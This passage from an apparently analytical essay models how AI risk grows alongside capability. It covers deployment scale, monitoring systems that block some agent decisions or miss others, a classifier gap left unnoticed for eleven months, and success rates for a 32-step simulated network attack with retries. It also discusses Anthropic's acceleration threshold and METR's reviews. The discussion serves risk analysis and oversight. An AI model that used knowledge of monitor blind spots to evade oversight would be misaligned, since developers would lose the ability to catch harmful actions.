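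The timing of the pauses also wasn't random, because companies paused in response to the behaviour of their most capable models. They often tightened security and moved staff to safety work at the same time, so slower progress afterwards could come from the pause itself or any of these other changes. The late chip delivery suggested earlier would be a better natural experiment, because its timing depends less on what the laboratory's models can do. An outside researcher studying one would need the laboratory's delivery dates, its compute use before and after, and the scores of its unreleased models.

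## From growth in capability to growth in risk

In the statement reproduced by Chan and Huamani, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish wrote that the pace of AI progress "determines how quickly the risks from advanced models increase". Risk also depends on how many people use a model, what they let it do, and how well its developer catches mistakes and misuse, all of which can change while the model stays the same.

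### Uses, failures and damage

Expected harm over a year can be written as

H = N × p × D,

where N is the number of uses, p is the chance that a use goes wrong, whether by accident or through deliberate misuse, and D is the average damage when one does.

Suppose a model handles 1 million tasks in a year and 1 in 100,000 goes wrong, resulting in 10 incidents. The next year the same model handles 10 million tasks, and better safeguards halve the failure rate to 1 in 200,000. Incidents rise fivefold to 50, although each use is safer and the model is no more capable.

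Anthropic has released real figures of this kind. Its research and engineering agents made more than 1 billion decisions in August 2026, and a monitoring system blocked about one in 47,000, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. That rate is tiny, but it amounts to at least 21,000 blocked decisions in a month. These aren't incidents, since the monitor stopped them and some were presumably false alarms. The figure also excludes any harmful decisions that the monitor missed.

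An input's share of capability growth can differ completely from its share of risk growth. Suppose the invented laboratory trains a larger model that fails half as often but does twice the damage per failure, because customers trust it with more important work. Suppose the laboratory also finds a cheaper way to run its models, and use rises tenfold.

| Change | Capability gained | Uses | Chance of failure | Damage per failure | Expected harm |
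|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger training run | 12 points | ×1 | ×½ | ×2 | ×1 |
| Cheaper running | 0 points | ×10 | ×1 | ×1 | ×10 |
| Both | 12 points | ×10 | ×½ | ×2 | ×10 |

Training compute accounted for all of the growth in capability but none of the growth in expected harm. The result could be the reverse with different numbers, for example if the larger model were the first that could help someone build a weapon.

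### Small gains on long tasks

Some kinds of harm require every step of a long task to succeed, so a small gain in capability can make a large difference. Suppose a model attempts a 32-step attack on a computer network, with the same chance s of completing each step, and its first failure ends the attempt. Its chance of completing the attack is then s³².

| Success per step | Chance of completing all 32 steps | Average number of steps completed |
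|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3% | 8.7 |
| 95% | 19% | 15.3 |
| 98% | 52% | 23.3 |
| 99% | 72% | 27.2 |

Raising the success rate per step from 95 to 98 per cent makes an attack 2.7 times as likely to succeed at every step, but a test of single steps would show a gain of three percentage points.

Attribution of risk again depends on the order in which the improvements are added. If better data and better algorithms each add 1.5 percentage points to the success rate per step, they contribute equally to capability by that measure. But the first improvement raises the chance of completing an attack by 13 percentage points and the second raises it by 20, so whichever comes second gets about 62 per cent of the credit for the added risk.

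The UK AI Security Institute tests models on a simulated network attack that also has 32 steps. The formula would describe such a test well only if the steps were about equally hard and the model couldn't retry a failed step. If a model succeeds at each step 95 per cent of the time and can retry each failed step once with the same chance of success, its success rate per step rises to 99.75 per cent, and it completes the whole attack 92 per cent of the time instead of 19. On a defended network, though, a failed attempt might set off an alarm.

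The steps may also differ in difficulty. Suppose 31 of them are trivial and the tenth succeeds 52 per cent of the time. The model still completes 52 per cent of attacks, and it gets through 21 steps on average, close to the 23 it would average with equal steps. Those two results alone would hardly distinguish the two cases. Data on where attempts stop would be more informative, because with one hard step every failed attempt would stop after the ninth step. General progress would then add almost nothing to the danger until the model learned to do the tenth.

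### What deployment adds and removes

Wider access brings in more people who want to do harm. If one user in a million would launch an attack, a model with 10,000 users probably has no attackers, while a model with 100 million users has about 100.

An agent's autonomy mostly affects how much damage a mistake can do. If someone checks the agent's work after every ten actions, a mistake can spoil at most nine later actions before anyone sees it, compared with 999 if the check comes after every thousand.

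Connected systems are more likely to fail together. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at once on its most-used internal platform in August, according to Business Today. Suppose each agent has a 1 in 30,000 chance of failing on a given day, so that one fails per day on average. If the failures are independent, the chance of ten or more on the same day is about one in nine million. If all the agents instead share a flaw that has a 1 in 30,000 chance of being triggered each day, the average is still one failure a day, but all 30,000 fail at once. Expected harm is the same in both cases unless D includes the extra damage from simultaneous failures.

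Deployment also produces information that helps developers reduce risk. At Anthropic, a second monitoring system reviews agents' work afterwards. It flagged one or two transcripts in every thousand for further review, and about 50 high-priority cases a week went to people. Such monitoring has to keep improving as use grows. Raising the share of harmful actions a monitor stops from 90 to 95 per cent halves the harm that gets through, but a doubling of use cancels the gain.

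Incident reports can be more valuable than their small number suggests, because a developer who fixes a flaw fixes it in every copy of the model, but the developer has to notice the flaw first. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company disclosed that it had failed for eleven months to notice a gap in one of its classifiers, which automatically filter dangerous requests. Risk in that period was higher than Anthropic believed, regardless of any change in capability.

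The same capability can help defenders. 80,000 Hours credits Mythos with finding thousands of previously unknown security flaws across every major operating system and web browser. Finding these flaws reduces risk once software makers fix them and users install the fixes. Until then, an attacker with a similar model could find and use the same flaws. So whether a more capable model makes networks safer depends partly on who gets it first and how long the fixes take.

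### Pauses as damping feedback

Incidents can also slow capability growth. Earlier in 2026, incidents involving their own models led OpenAI and Anthropic to restrict training or releases. This is damping feedback, in which capability rises, an incident follows, and the developer slows the inputs to the next model.

In the amplification formula, damping has a negative strength. If the research and revenue loops had a combined strength of 0.6, they would multiply long-run growth by 2.5. If restrictions also tightened steadily with capability and contributed −0.3, the total would be 0.3 and the multiplier would fall to 1.43. A single pause lowers long-run growth much less, because growth can return to its earlier rate afterwards.

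According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment (getting the model to behave as intended). This is the longest Anthropic delay reported so far, and Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident had triggered it. Anthropic also stopped general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. In this case, the feedback comes from problems the company expects.

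Nobody can yet measure the delay's effect, since the delay had not ended when Amodei announced it and he said it might be extended. At the pace METR estimated for Anthropic, six weeks of progress is about three points on the AECI. The actual loss should be smaller, because researchers can keep improving methods during the delay. The company can also still use unreleased models internally, so stopping releases limits customers' use without necessarily weakening the research loop.

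Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. This small gap is also a reason to doubt that one company's pause will slow the industry much. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and customers who want a newer model can switch providers.

A second measure acts on the loop more directly. When Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, it now waits 14 days before letting that model help develop later ones, although the model may do safety work during the wait. Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days. If each generation of models can't begin until the last one is available for research, a 14-day wait allows at most 26 generations a year, and a 60- to 90-day wait allows at most four to six. Training takes time too, so the 14-day wait probably has little effect at present.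 It would matter if AI made the other stages very fast, which is when Ord's minimum generation time prevents a runaway.

Critics object to the legal version of the limit. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argues that Amodei has a plan for controlling AI but not the officials who would enforce the limit. Le Pogam also argues that the rules would favour established laboratories with many lawyers.

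### Anthropic's acceleration threshold

Anthropic has also written attribution into its Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing catastrophic risks. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, explain that the earlier policy set capability levels with matching safeguards and included a commitment to pause. Anthropic meets the current version's threshold for automated research if it has a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI doubles the pace of progress.

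Zinner sets out the conditions for the second. Anthropic must observe or expect two years' worth of progress in one year, measured against both the fastest extended progress it has seen without significant help from AI and the pace it would expect now without such help. Automation, rather than more staff or compute, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. The trend must also seem likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues. Anthropic reworded the definition in April 2026 after readers pointed out that it could be clearer.

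Meeting the threshold doesn't require Anthropic to stop. The company plans to record all critical AI development and use AI to look for security threats, including threats from its own models. It also plans to strengthen its security research and test alignment more systematically. It recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but says it cannot commit to following them on its own.

### METR's two reviews

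METR has reviewed Anthropic's case on automated research twice. In the February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Besides the weaknesses of its staff survey, Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative and overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research long before automating it fully. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone, but later evidence, including its own tests of the model, led it to agree.

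The second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), covered the August report. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. These findings are consistent because the threshold is an early warning about the pace of progress, which can speed up while a laboratory's present models are still unable to cause a catastrophe. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed by then.

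### Whether Anthropic has crossed the line

Anthropic's position changed quickly in the autumn. Its system cards, the safety documents it publishes with new models, had put the acceleration at 1.5 or more for Claude Opus 5.5 and 1.7 for Claude Haiku 5.5. On 2 November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, said the model had probably not met it. The next day, Anthropic told investors it had determined that the threshold was met, based on future models and its overall rate of progress. Both statements can be correct, because the first concerns a single model and the second concerns the company's direction.

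Four days before the filing, Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on its assessment, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Ord read the same test scores as showing 1.4 times the old pace, which would put the company well short of it. METR's estimate of about two, with 1.3 and 3 both believable, is too uncertain to show which of them is right.

The policy's two comparisons also give different results. On METR's central figures, the pace is 1.9 times the old rate but, as calculated earlier, only 1.6 times what it would be without AI's added help. The table shows the same calculation for the ends of METR's confidence interval and for other possible shares.

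| Pace relative to the old rate | AI caused 50% of the acceleration | AI caused 80% | AI caused all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 1.9 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| 2.8 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 2.8 |

Every entry in the bottom row would satisfy a rule based only on the total rate. If the rule instead requires twice the pace there would be without AI, a total of 2.8 is not enough when AI caused half of the acceleration. Anthropic may not apply its second comparison this literally. It also counts expected progress, so it can declare the threshold met before the measured pace reaches two.

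### Why attribution makes the rule harder to apply

We can estimate the total rate of progress from the scores of finished models. Attributing part of that progress to AI also requires an estimate of how fast the same laboratory would have moved without AI's help, which nobody observes. Making that estimate involves deciding whether the compute that runs Claude for researchers counts as AI or as compute, and whether researchers would have found a method a month later without Claude's help. Reasonable people could answer these questions differently and so disagree about whether the same laboratory has crossed the threshold.

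Outsiders can test released models, but they are also less able to check what caused a model's gains, because that evidence comes from internal records and Anthropic redacted most of what METR found informative. According to Zinner, the redacted material included forecasts for future models, which matter greatly when the company bases its decision on what it expects. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that critics doubt METR can serve as a check on Anthropic while it depends on the company for access. Anthropic has promised six METR staff access similar to an employee's, but it can still decide how much evaluators see. A company that wanted to avoid crossing the line could credit more of its progress to hiring or data, and few people could dispute this.

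Delay adds to the problem. In its October filing, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. A week later it added that this had happened before. Working out the cause takes even longer, and by then the models being measured may be helping to build their successors.

The total rate of progress, whatever its cause, seems the better trigger for adding precautions. When the pace doubles, safety testers and the people who repair software or write laws have half as long to deal with each advance. Attribution is still useful for judging how long the acceleration is likely to last, which the total rate does not show. One unusually large training run could double the pace for a year without making the next year any faster, whereas acceleration caused by AI might compound.
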